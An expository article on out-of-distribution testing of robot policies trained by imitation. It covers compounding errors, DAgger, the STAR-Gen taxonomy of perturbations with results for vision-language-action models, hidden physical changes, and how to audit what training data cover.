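# Out-of-distribution testing of robots trained by imitation

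## Why do robots trained by imitation fail outside their training data?

Out-of-distribution testing means running a trained robot in conditions that appear rarely or not at all in its training data, to find out where it stops working. It matters a great deal for robots trained by imitation, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written movement rules. A person performs the task many times, usually by operating the robot remotely, and a computer fits a program, called a policy, that turns what the robot senses into movements like the person's. The examples constrain the policy only in the situations they cover. In other situations, the policy keeps producing movements at the same rate, but nothing in training has checked them.

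### From a demonstration to a policy

*Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses an ordinary set-up for training a robot by imitation. A UR5e, an industrial robot arm with a two-fingered gripper, stands in front of a table, with one camera on a tripod and another on the arm's wrist. In the hardest of four tasks, the robot has to put a slice of toast into a toaster slot only slightly larger than the slice. An operator remotely guides the arm through the whole task 50 times, and each run counts as one demonstration.

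During a demonstration, the computer stores an observation and an action many times a second. The observation consists of the camera images and the joint readings, and the action is the command that the arm received at that moment. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), each action is a list of desired joint positions and one number for the gripper. Each pair of observation and action is one training example. At ten pairs a second, a 20-second demonstration yields 200 examples, and 50 such demonstrations yield 10,000.

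Behaviour cloning trains a neural network to predict the action in each pair from the observation. If π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action a after observation o, training looks for the policy that maximises

sum of log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs.

Taking logarithms turns a product of many probabilities into a sum, which is easier to optimise. The formula measures how well the robot matches the demonstrator, as a proxy for success, and has no term for whether the toast ends up in the toaster.

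Most current policies predict a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, instead of a single action. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Single-action policies succeeded in 68.9% of trials and chunked policies in 89.2%. The drawback of chunking is that the robot carries out part or all of a chunk before it uses a new observation.

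A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a network that has already learned from images and text, and also takes a written instruction as input. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a VLA that joins a vision-language network of 4 billion parameters to a smaller network that generates the actions. Its training data include demonstrations, failed attempts, robots' own runs, video of people and web data. This breadth helped π0.7 fold a t-shirt on a robot for which the data contained no laundry folding. But the training objective is still an approximate form of the sum above, with the instruction and recent observations added to the inputs, so the model still depends on what its training data contain.

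### Inside and outside the data

Suppose an operator marks points 10 cm apart in a 40 cm square on a table and records the robot picking up a cup from each point. The training distribution describes how often each situation occurs in the recordings, and its support is roughly the set of situations that occur at all. If the cup is placed between four marks, the policy has to interpolate, or blend what it learned at the neighbouring points. If the cup is 10 cm beyond the last row, the policy has to extrapolate. A cup on a mark can also be out of distribution if the table is now 5 cm higher, so the term "out of distribution" means little without specifying what differs from the training data, such as the cup's position or height.

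Interpolation tends to be safer than extrapolation because two nearby examples with similar actions constrain the fitted function between them, while no example constrains it beyond the edge of the training data. Interpolation can still fail when demonstrations of similar situations show different actions. If half the demonstrations pass a vase on the left and half on the right, a policy that averages them drives into the vase.

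Doshi, Bagatella and Coros (2024), in *Problem Space Transformations for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Behavioural Cloning*, imagine fitting a smooth probability density to the recorded states and count a state as in distribution if its density reaches a chosen threshold. A stricter definition would put every new observation outside the data, because no two camera images are identical. The boundary therefore depends on the threshold the engineer picks and on how the engineer describes the state. A cup in a new place has new coordinates relative to the robot's base, but its coordinates relative to the gripper can match those of a cup in the recordings. Policies that Doshi and colleagues trained on gripper-centred coordinates coped better with certain new positions, in three simulated tasks and in pushing on a real robot.

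### A changed world and a drifting robot

A robot can leave its training data in two ways. The simpler way is for conditions to differ from those in the recordings. All 50 toaster demonstrations used a single camera position and a single arm position, which the experimenters then changed. In one test they moved the table, the objects and the tripod together, 8 cm to the left and 6 cm away from the arm. The tripod camera still had almost the same view of the toaster, but the arm had to reach a different place. A policy that had tied that view to fixed joint positions would move the toast to where the toaster used to be. Lighting, objects and the wording of instructions can also change, among other things.

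A robot can also end up outside its training data when nothing in its environment has changed. Small errors in the policy's first few actions can put the gripper a centimetre to the left of anywhere the operator took it. The policy has no example for that state, so its next action is likely to be worse and to move the gripper further from the training data.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a 2026 textbook, defines covariate shift as a mismatch between the data seen in training and the data met at deployment. This definition covers both changed surroundings and drift, although writers on imitation usually mean drift. An engineer can spot a changed table before the robot moves by comparing the room with the training recordings, but drift shows up only when the policy runs, because the policy's own actions produce the states it must handle.

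The classic case of drift is ALVINN, a small neural network built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a modified Chevy van along roads. Pomerleau explains in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network took in a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and put out a steering direction. It learned in about five minutes by watching a person drive. Because the person drove well, the van stayed in the middle of the road, and the recordings held no example of steering back from the edge. Laskey, Lee and Goldberg (2017) write in *DART* that, with such data, the car drifted to the side of the road and could not recover.

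Pomerleau generated the missing examples with software that shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more. In these, the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres from its true position, and a simple steering model supplied the correction for each. This worked because the geometry of a camera above a road is known, but no comparably simple method exists for a gripper that has just tipped over a cup.

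ALVINN also had trouble when the road differed from its training data. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When the van drove back the other way, the ditch was on the left and the van swerved from side to side. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes an earlier version that learned from artificial images of roads that curved less than the test road, and that version failed on a sharp bend.

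These cases are easy to confuse. *Look Before You Act* (2026) studies robots that move a wrist camera to look around before they start work, so they begin from views unlike the first frames of the demonstrations. The paper cautions that this mismatch alone does not prove that the input lies outside the range of the full training data, or that the mismatch caused a failure. A view that is unusual as a first frame may be common halfway through a demonstration.

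### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved an upper limit on the harm drift can cause. They considered a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator's with average probability e on the states the demonstrator visits, its expected total cost is at most T²e higher than the demonstrator's.

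With e = 0.001, T = 50 steps and each wrong action counted as 1, a trial would contain 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 wrong actions on average if errors did not compound. The bound allows up to 50² × 0.001 = 2.5, which is fifty times as many.

A policy could reach 2.5 wrong steps by making all its errors on the demonstrator's path at the first step. Since e is an average over the 50 steps, the probability of an error at that step could be as high as 0.05. The policy would then make no errors in 95 trials out of 100. In the other five, the first action takes the robot somewhere no demonstrator went, and every later action may be wrong as well, which gives an average of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 wrong steps per trial. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the same reasoning gives at most about 1.3. So T²e is an upper bound, and policies that can return to the demonstrator's path will stay well below it.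 The bound's growth should worry a tester, because doubling the task length raises it to 10 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 without compounding.

### Collecting corrections where the robot goes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The robot then runs its own policy, and the demonstrator gives the right action for each state the robot reached. The computer adds these corrections to the earlier data and trains a new policy on all of it, and the cycle repeats. Over several rounds, the data come to include the states that the robot's own mistakes lead to.

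With DAgger, the extra cost is at most about uTe, where e is now the error rate on the states the robot visits. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. When recovery takes a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. But if the wrong action pushes a glass off the table, u can be as large as T, and DAgger loses its advantage over behaviour cloning.

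Ross and colleagues tested behaviour cloning and DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. More laps of human driving did not improve the behaviour-cloning policy, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training, each adding one lap of data.

DAgger is harder to use on physical robots. Laskey and colleagues used it to teach a robot to reach objects in clutter and got a 90% success rate, but the supervisors had to say afterwards what the robot should have done, without seeing the effect of their corrections. In a study with ten people on a related task, plain behaviour cloning did better than DAgger. DAgger also requires the robot to run a bad policy for much of the training, which is risky around people. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes a variant, HG-DAgger, that lets the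 expert take control when the robot gets into an unsafe state and hand it back afterwards. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that DAgger's theoretical bound depends on how low an error the policy can achieve on the visited states, and that it does not guarantee performance with finite data.

DART, a method developed by Laskey and colleagues, adds small random disturbances to the operator's commands during recording. The operator has to correct for these disturbances, so the data include corrections without the unfinished policy being run. In a bed-making task with unfamiliar objects on the bed, a robot trained with DART covered 97% of the bed with the sheet, compared with 63% for one trained by behaviour cloning.

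### What later theory changed

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, for a given number of demonstrations, the extra cost of behaviour cloning can grow linearly with T rather than quadratically, even without DAgger-style corrections. They assume that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, the network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, the same network is used at every step, and training uses the log-probability objective. Under these conditions DAgger has no general advantage.

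That picture fits robot arms poorly because joint commands are continuous and a learned policy almost never reproduces one exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed systems in which a smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone can make execution errors exponentially larger in T than its error on the demonstrations, even though disturbances die out by themselves and the demonstrator moves smoothly. Behaviour cloning avoids this problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the path. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that action chunks prevent the exponential growth when the system is stable without feedback, and that noise added during recording can prevent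 it in systems without that stability. Lazzati and colleagues again find growth of order T² for arms that take target positions as commands, as many do.

In the worst case, the robot's error grows anywhere from linearly to exponentially, depending on assumptions that an engineer can rarely verify for a real kitchen. All of these results also assume that the robot works in the same environment where the demonstrations were collected. Corrections collected around one table teach the policy to recover at that table, but may not teach it to recover at a different one.

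### What ordinary scores miss

Engineers usually hold out some demonstrations from training and measure how well the policy predicts the actions in them. This score doesn't measure drift, because the next observation comes from the recording regardless of what the policy predicted. Lazzati and colleagues found several simulated tasks on which single-action and chunked policies had about the same error on held-out demonstrations but very different success rates. The score also can't show how the policy would perform in a changed environment, because the held-out demonstrations come from the same room as the rest.

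Trials under nominal conditions, the ordinary conditions of training, are better in one respect, because the robot acts and drift can happen. But they show only drift that begins from familiar arrangements, and they can easily miss even that. The worst-case policy above fails in one trial out of 20, so 20 trials would show no failures 36% of the time.

Demonstrations recorded in one setup don't show how a policy will behave when the setup changes. In the demonstrations used in *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models*, the toaster always stood in the same spot. One policy might find the slot by looking at it, and another might repeat the same final arm movement every time. Both could predict the actions in held-out demonstrations equally well and succeed in every trial with the toaster in that spot, so someone has to move the toaster to tell them apart.

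## What kinds of change can take a robot outside its training data?

Moving the toaster is one of many changes a tester could make. The kitchen could be darker, the instruction could use different words, a bagel could replace the toast, or one of the arm's joints could be worn. Nobody can test every change, so a tester needs a list of the kinds of change and some idea of whether a good result on one kind carries over to the others. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) drew up such a list, STAR-Gen, in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* and tried it on real robots.

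### Changes relative to a base task

The obvious way to describe a new situation is to compare it with the whole training corpus. This is very hard for a large corpus, which may hold tens of thousands of recordings from many rooms and robots. STAR-Gen therefore starts from a base task, a familiar version of something the user wants done, and describes each test condition as a perturbation, or stated change, to that task. A task here consists of a distribution of starting arrangements, an instruction and a rule for success. Three formal tests then classify the perturbation:

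- It is visual if the distribution of camera images at the start of a trial changes.
- It is semantic if the instruction changes.
- It is behavioural if the expert's distribution of actions changes, meaning that someone doing the task correctly would now move differently.

The behavioural test is whether the correct behaviour changes, regardless of what the robot does. If a policy swerves because the plate is now orange, the change is still only visual, because an expert would move exactly as before.

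A perturbation can meet several tests at once. Moving a carrot on the counter, for example, changes both the image and the reach needed to grasp it. A perturbation has to meet at least one of the three tests, so there are 2³ − 1 = 7 categories. Within these categories, Gao and colleagues group related factors into a total of 22 axes. Lighting and blur, for instance, are two factors on one visual axis.

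| Category | Axes | What changes along them |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 4 | Image-wide effects such as lighting; background and distractors; appearance of task objects; camera viewpoint |
| Semantic | 5 | Rephrasing; naming an object by a property such as colour, by its place among other objects, by its use to people, or through outside knowledge |
| Behavioural | 2 | Hidden properties of an object, such as mass; hidden properties of the scene, such as surface friction |
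| Visual and behavioural | 5 | Object position; surface height or clutter in the way; object size and shape; a different robot; swapping the roles of two arms |
| Semantic and behavioural | 4 | Manner ("slowly"); a new goal location; a different object already in the scene; a new verb |
| Visual and semantic | 1 | A new colour, when the instruction names the colour |
| All three | 1 | A new object |

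### "Put carrot on plate"

One of the base tasks was "put carrot on plate", in a toy kitchen with a sink. Gao and colleagues tested three VLAs on it: OpenVLA, the smaller MiniVLA and a third-party reimplementation of π0, an earlier relative of the π0.7 model described above. Each policy had five trials per condition. The table totals their successes on some of the changes.

| Change | Category | Successes in 15 trials |
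|---|---|---|
| None | Base task | 12 |
| Corn and a salt shaker as distractors | Visual | 10 |
| Orange plate | Visual | 9 |
| Camera moved | Visual | 1 |
| "Lift carrot and place on plate" | Semantic | 12 |
| Carrot called "the orange object" | Semantic | 8 |
| Carrot called the object on the counter | Semantic | 0 |
| Carrot described by the colour of a basketball | Semantic | 0 |
| Carrot slightly farther from the robot | Visual and behavioural | 7 |
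| Sink and counter lower relative to the robot | Visual and behavioural | 10 |
| Baby carrot | Visual and behavioural | 2 |
| "Put carrot in sink" | Semantic and behavioural | 13 |
| Ball in place of the carrot, "put ball on plate" | All three | 4 |
| Heavier or more slippery carrot that looks the same | Behavioural | Not tested |

In the remaining category, the image and the wording change but the correct movement stays the same. An example needs a different base instruction, such as "put the orange carrot on the plate." If the tester swapped in a purple carrot of the same shape, the instruction would have to say "purple" instead of "orange."

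In the "object on the counter" condition, the carrot lay on the counter and a knife in the sink. A second base task, "put knife on plate", started from the same arrangement, so a policy couldn't tell from the picture alone which object to move. All three policies failed every time, although they had usually completed the same movement when the instruction said "carrot".

The same object can cause different kinds of change depending on where it is. A salt shaker at the back of the counter changes only the image. If it stands between the gripper and the carrot, the expert has to go around it, so the change is behavioural as well.

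### Results from the toy kitchen

The kitchen was a replica of a scene in Bridge V2, a public dataset of robot demonstrations. The other two base tasks were "flip pot upright" and "put plate in sink". To make sure the base tasks were familiar, Gao and colleagues recorded 10 or 50 new demonstrations of each and trained the policies on these together with Bridge V2. They also regularly compared the live camera image with the demonstrations and adjusted the scene when it had drifted. To vary the sink, they lowered it relative to the robot by raising the robot's table, and used software to recolour it in the camera images before the policy received them.

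They chose 55 perturbations on 13 of the 22 axes. With the four base tasks, that made 59 conditions. They tested three policies five times each on every condition, for a total of 885 trials. The published counts add up to 51 successes in 60 trials on the base tasks (85%) and 311 in 825 on the perturbed ones (38%).

Success rates varied widely between axes. The policies succeeded in 69% of trials when the plate changed colour, 62% when the surface was lower and 53% when an object started in a new pose, but only 13% when the camera moved. They did about as badly when the instruction identified an object by its location (18%) or when it required outside knowledge or contained a typing error (15%). These language results are surprising because the models were built on networks that had learned from huge amounts of text. When an object's size or shape changed, the policies succeeded in 23% of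 trials.

A larger training set helped on some axes. Gao and colleagues compared a version of OpenVLA trained on Bridge V2 with one trained on a much larger mixture of data from many robots. Average success on the visual-and-behavioural axes rose from 22% to 48%, but it did not improve significantly for moved cameras, objects of a new size or shape, or objects identified by their location, where the policy trained only on Bridge V2 had performed worst.

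The same change can affect two tasks very differently. With the camera moved, the π0 policy put the knife on the plate in all five trials and the carrot in none. A tester who tried only the knife would have concluded that the policy could handle that camera position.

### Does passing one kind of test predict passing another?

Gao and colleagues also calculated how the policies' success rates on one axis correlated with their success rates on another. A correlation near 1 means that policies that do relatively well on one axis also do relatively well on the other, and a correlation near 0 means there is no such pattern. The average correlation was 0.84 between visual axes, 0.36 between visual-and-behavioural axes, −0.07 between semantic axes, and 0.02 between axes in different categories.

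Semantic changes to the instruction affected the policies differently. When the instruction named the object by its colour, OpenVLA succeeded in 8 of 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 for each of the other two policies. When the instruction used different verbs, OpenVLA succeeded in 6 of 20 and the others in 11 each. Identifying an object by its colour and understanding that "lift and place" can mean "put" seem to be separate skills, even though both involve language.

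These correlations are weak evidence, though. Recalculating from the published counts for just the three main policies reproduces 0.84 and −0.07, so each correlation is based on three points, which is too few to establish that two abilities are independent. The highest average in the study, 0.87 for the semantic-and-behavioural axes, comes from a single pair of axes.

On the carrot task, the π0 policy succeeded in all five trials with a lower sink and all five with a rephrased instruction, but failed all five with a moved camera. Success under one kind of change did not guarantee success under another, and an overall score of 38% would not show these differences, so a tester has to test each kind of change that matters and report the results separately.

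### Two arms and longer tasks

The second study used ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, and policies trained on thousands of hours of demonstrations. The 17 base tasks included folding a dress and tightening the cap of a water bottle. The study tested 68 perturbations on seven axes and scored progress through the task instead of outright success. The perturbations came from an earlier evaluation of Google's Gemini Robotics model, and Gao and colleagues sorted them into their own axes, so the scheme can also organise tests that other people designed.

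Gemini Robotics On-Device, Google's own VLA, consistently did better than a reimplementation of π0 and a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random sequence. It could follow instructions translated into another language, which the other two almost entirely failed to do. The study had 390 trials for 85 conditions, fewer than five per condition across all three policies combined, which is enough to compare averages over an axis but not individual conditions.

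### Changes that no camera shows

A purely behavioural change leaves the first image and the instruction unchanged, so the policy cannot detect it before the robot moves. For example, a full carton of milk looks like an empty one but is heavier. Gao and colleagues included two axes for such changes, but neither was among the 13 axes they tested in the toy kitchen.

Several research groups studied hidden changes in 2026. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) made containers heavier without changing their shape in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. For example, a milk carton went from 32 to 309 grams, and the instruction now called it "full". People lift heavier objects more slowly, but most of the six VLAs gave nearly the same lifting commands as before. The differences were no larger than those between repeated trials with the original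 object.

Every model succeeded less often with full containers, but mostly because the object's name had changed, not because of the added weight. SmolVLA, a small open model, dropped from 71% to 12% with full containers, and it dropped almost as much when Xu changed only the object's name. For all six models, success was at most 8 percentage points lower with the heavier container than with a container of the original weight that was called "empty". Xu's tests with open mugs and bowls lack a similar control. The coffee or soup that made the container heavier was also visible, so these tests can't separate the effect of weight from the effect of appearance.

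Larger hidden changes reduce performance more. In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran five policies in simulation under eleven physical changes, including an unseen load on the arm, a weakened joint and a delay in the controller. Average success was 27.8%. In one example, a robot was carrying a box of cream cheese under a load of 35 newtons, about the weight of 3.6 kilograms. It planned the right movement but stopped short of the basket because the arm sagged.

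The robot's joint readings may show a change that the camera can't. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used these readings to correct the robot's commands. After each action chunk, their program compares the arm's motion with the commands it received. If the arm moved only half as far as it should have, the program scales up the next commands. This raised the average success rate to 62.9% without retraining. But the robot has to move, and often touch the object, before there is anything to measure, which may be too late to avoid spilling a full glass.

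*RoboTwin-Phys* (2026) presents a benchmark that varies 13 physical attributes. According to *RoboAda*, the success rate of π0.5, a successor of π0, fell from 76.8% to 31.6% on this benchmark, whereas changes to appearance and layout alone lowered the policies' success rates by at most 6 points. Hidden factors can't explain the whole drop, because the benchmark also varied the table geometry and the camera position, and moving the camera can matter a lot, as the toy kitchen showed.

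Other tests isolate the hidden factor more cleanly. In one test from *ForceHarness* (2026), a cube weighs either 0.15 or 0.60 kg. The instruction gives the range of possible weights but not the actual weight, so the robot has to lift the cube to find out. *PhyDEX* (2026) uses three printed cubes that look alike: one uniform, one with a metal insert near a corner, and one hollow. The test with the hollow cube also puts slippery tape on the gripper's fingers, so both weight and friction change, and either could cause a failure.

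### How the lists have changed

Earlier lists mostly covered what the camera sees. In *KitchenShift* (2021), Xing, Gupta and colleagues varied lighting, camera view and the orientation of objects in a simulated kitchen, and found that policies trained by imitation were not robust to these changes. Two later simulated benchmarks, Factor World and COLOSSEUM, covered more. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, Factor World also has background changes and surface height or clutter, while COLOSSEUM has hidden object properties but no changes of object position. None of the three has an axis for the wording of the instruction, which mattered less before policies routinely took written instructions. COLOSSEUM also has a factor for the "receiver object", such as the rack in "put wine in rack", but a task like "flip pot upright" has no receiver object. STAR-Gen's categories apply to every task, although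 some of its axes don't suit every task.

Benchmarks from late 2026 still list different kinds of change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) has 42 perturbations, sorted by what the experimenter alters: the task layout, the surroundings, the observations, the execution of actions, the robot or the language. It doesn't vary mass or friction. Its main addition is a set of 20 perturbations that happen in the middle of a trial. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7% of trials when the container for the object was in a new place from the start, but in only 29.2% when the container moved during the trial. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with success in 6.3% of trials when the camera was displaced throughout and 60.8% when it was disturbed partway through.

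STAR-Gen doesn't handle this distinction well. Its visual test uses only the images from the start of a trial, so moving a plate halfway through would count as purely behavioural, like a hidden change of mass, even though the move is visible to the camera.

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) combines clutter with three groups of changes, to the image, the wording of the instructions and the objects. Bottles, plant pots and other obstacles stand in the space the arm moved through in the demonstrations, so the robot has to steer around them. Many earlier benchmarks put their distractors outside the robot's path, where they test only whether the policy can ignore them.

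Researchers often test fewer kinds of change when trials are expensive. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, tested a real two-armed robot on changes in language, position, object and visual background, and on new combinations of familiar objects. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-DexBench*, ran 20 ordinary trials of each simulated task and 20 more for each of four kinds of change: camera, lighting, physical and spatial. *RoboDojo* (2026) instead groups its tasks by ability, such as memory or precision, and *X2Real* (2026) separates deciding what to do from carrying it out. Grouping by ability can help a developer decide what to improve, but it is less useful for predicting whether the robot will work on a higher table.

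Because the lists differ, two scores with the same label may measure different things. In STAR-Gen, a "visual" score includes camera movement, but in Xu, Shi and colleagues' study it covers only backgrounds and distractors. Testers also leave out axes that don't suit a task. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) uses four of the five axes from LIBERO-PRO, an earlier benchmark, and applies each only to tasks where it makes sense, so the scores for different axes come from different sets of tasks.

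### What a list of axes leaves out

STAR-Gen deals with single changes, whereas a new kitchen differs from the old one in many ways at once. Gao and colleagues ran a small experiment with two changes at a time. With the knife moved to the right and the sink lowered, the π0 policy succeeded in all five trials, as it had with each change alone. OpenVLA succeeded in three of five trials with each change alone and in none with both, though five trials are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that drop.

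*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a much larger drop. Five policies succeeded in at least 69% of trials when the fit between object and container changed, and in at least 86% when the object's colour changed, but in only 9% to 13% when both changed. This drop may come from how the experimenters built the combined scenes rather than from a real interaction between colour and fit. The test set has eight tasks and all five policies succeeded in about one in eight trials, so perhaps one task still worked and the other seven failed because of the way their scenes were built. Other pairs of changes, such as a new object size with a new table texture, did little harm.

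STAR-Gen also assumes short tasks, so it has no axis for doing familiar steps in a new order. It doesn't measure the size of a change either. Moving a carrot 2 cm and moving it 40 cm are on the same axis, and the tester still has to choose the distance.

The seven categories are complete for policies that take only images and text, because they cover every combination of the three tests. A policy with touch sensors or a microphone would need more categories. The 22 axes are not guaranteed to be complete, because Gao and colleagues chose them from problems in earlier papers. They acknowledge that the grouping is subjective and that other axes may exist. For example, a delay in the robot's controller can change the commands an expert would send, so it belongs in the behavioural category, but the two axes there cover only objects and the scene. Someone working down the list would probably never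 test it. The project's website, *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Policies*, has a tool in which an AI model suggests new test conditions from a photo of the scene, but the user first has to choose an axis from the list, so the tool doesn't help find missing axes.

Finally, a task can differ from the base task and still resemble the training data. "Put carrot in sink" was a new instruction relative to "put carrot on plate", and the three policies succeeded in 13 of 15 trials. They may have generalised well, but Bridge V2 also contains demonstrations of a robot putting a cup into a slightly different sink, so the test may have been closer to the training data than its label suggests.

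## How can engineers tell what the training data cover?

Whether "put carrot in sink" was new to the robot depends on what Bridge V2 and the rest of the training data contain. Engineers can check this without running the robot, using methods that range from reading the collection log to comparing the shapes of whole movements. For each method, someone first has to decide which differences between episodes count, so the methods miss differences that nobody thought of.

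### Auditing the labels and records

The simplest check is to take one factor at a time and count the demonstrations for each of its values. Suppose a team has recorded demonstrations of a robot picking up a cup and logged the table height, lighting, cup position, cup type and camera position for each one. A value with no demonstrations is a gap, and a value with two or three is close to one. For a factor that varies continuously, the engineer also checks the range and spacing of the values. If every table was 70 or 90 cm high, the robot would have to interpolate for a table of 80 cm and extrapolate for one of 100 cm.

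Counting demonstrations by the object's starting position can reveal a lopsided dataset. Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, recorded demonstrations of a low-cost robot arm putting a marker into a pen holder. The marker started at one of five positions, more often on the robot's left than on its right. A policy trained on these demonstrations has fewer examples to learn from on the right, and engineers can see this from the count before running a trial.

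An audit of training data can cover only what somebody recorded. Ai and colleagues labeled π0.7's training episodes with their length, the quality of the execution on a scale of 1 to 5, and the segments in which the robot made a mistake. These labels help the model distinguish good examples from bad ones, and an auditor could use them to count failures, but they don't include the height of the table.

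If the log doesn't record a factor, an engineer can label a random sample of the videos by hand or with a vision-language model. If none of 300 sampled videos shows a glass cup, glass cups probably appear in fewer than about 1% of the episodes. In a corpus of 50,000 episodes, that could still be several hundred, so a sample is useful for finding what is common but is weak evidence that something is absent.

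### Counting combinations

A log may show 200 demonstrations on a high table and 200 in dim light, but none on a high table in dim light. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) write in *Teach and Grow* that physical conditions such as object position, camera placement, clutter and material interact, so covering each one separately does not cover their combinations.

Suppose each of the five factors in the cup log has four values. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations, and at 50 demonstrations each the team would have to record 51,200. A cheaper goal is pairwise coverage, which means recording every pair of values, such as table height 2 with lighting 3, at least once. Five factors form 10 pairs of factors, and each of these has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 160. One configuration of the scene contains 10 of them, so the team needs at least 16 configurations. Sixteen are enough if the team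 chooses them well:

| | Lighting 1 | Lighting 2 | Lighting 3 | Lighting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table height 1 | 1-1-1 | 2-3-4 | 3-4-2 | 4-2-3 |
| Table height 2 | 2-2-2 | 1-4-3 | 4-3-1 | 3-1-4 |
| Table height 3 | 3-3-3 | 4-1-2 | 1-2-4 | 2-4-1 |
| Table height 4 | 4-4-4 | 3-2-1 | 2-1-3 | 1-3-2 |

The numbers in each cell give the cup position, the cup type and the camera position. The 16 configurations are only 1.6% of the 1,024 possible ones, but together they contain each of the 160 possible pairs of values exactly once. They also contain a quarter of the 640 possible combinations of three values.

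A second team records a base configuration and then changes one factor at a time. It also ends up with 16 configurations, the base plus one for each of three new values of five factors. A factor-by-factor audit would find all 20 values in both datasets. But the second team has recorded only 70 of the 160 pairs of values, or 44%, because it never changed two factors at once.

The idea comes from software testing. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) cites a series of studies in which one or two parameters caused most software failures, and combinations of three or more caused progressively fewer. Testing all pairs should therefore catch many bugs. The argument is weaker for training data, because a single demonstration of a pair may have almost no effect on what a policy learns, whereas a single test can expose a bug in ordinary code. Engineers should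 also count how many demonstrations contain each pair.

An overall percentage can also hide poor coverage of particular parameters. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues with four yes-or-no parameters, a set of tests contains 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. For one pair of parameters, however, it contains only two of the four possible pairs of values, or 50%. They treat this lowest figure as particularly important because it shows where there is the least evidence.

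Covering every possible combination is more than a team needs if the robot will only ever meet a few of them. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a measure that compares two datasets with each other instead. For combinations of t values, the set-difference coverage is

(number of combinations in deployment but not in training) ÷ (number of combinations in deployment).

A score of 0 means that the training data contain every combination the robot will meet, and a score of 1 means that they contain none.

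Suppose a customer's kitchen has table height 2 and lighting 3 and otherwise matches the second team's base configuration. The kitchen contains 10 pairs of values. The team has recorded all of them except height 2 with lighting 3, so the score is 0.1. For the 16 configurations in the table, the pairwise score is 0 in any kitchen that the listed values can describe, but combinations of three values can still be missing. A kitchen with camera position 2 and value 1 for everything else contains 10 such combinations. The table has only four of them, so the score with t = 3 is 0.6.

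The measure requires a description of the deployment, which a team may not have before the robot is sold. Someone also has to divide continuous factors, such as table height, into bins. If one bin runs from 70 to 80 cm, tables of 71 and 79 cm count as the same height, although the difference may make a gripper miss a handle.

### Searching for the closest episodes

Counting combinations requires a common list of factors, which a corpus with thousands of different tasks rarely has. An engineer can instead search the corpus for the episodes closest to the new task and watch them. A text search looks through the labels for the names of objects and actions. In an embedding search, a neural network turns the new instruction or a photo of the new scene into a list of numbers, and a program returns the episodes whose lists are closest to it.

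An embedding search can find episodes whose labels use different words, but what counts as similar depends on the network. It may place two pictures of the same kitchen close together even though the robot is wiping the counter in one and opening a drawer in the other. The network may also miss differences that matter. Sirigiri and colleagues recorded a robot opening a drawer under five lighting conditions, but their measure of variety did not distinguish between the conditions, probably because its image features barely change with overall brightness. Engineers can also use distances in the policy's own embedding to predict failures rather than to find related episodes.

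Physical Intelligence, the company that built π0.7, described a search of this kind when it announced the model in April 2026. The robot's task was to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, and the company had collected no demonstrations of it. Given only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps: grasp the handle, open the fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in, close the fryer. The team then used the instructions from several of these sessions to train a second policy that issues the steps itself. With that policy the robot did about as well as with live coaching, and nobody had to record new movements by remote control.

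Ai and colleagues wanted to know where the robot had learned what an air fryer is. After a lot of searching, they found two episodes from a home, which they describe as a robot closing an air fryer. One was labeled "push the frying basket into the airfryer" and the other "put the basket of the airfryer on the leftmost side of the counter". They also found related data in DROID, an open-source dataset recorded with a Franka robot arm. All of these episodes looked quite different from what π0.7 did with the sweet potato. Ai and colleagues think π0.7's knowledge came from robot episodes combined with the web images and text used in pretraining.

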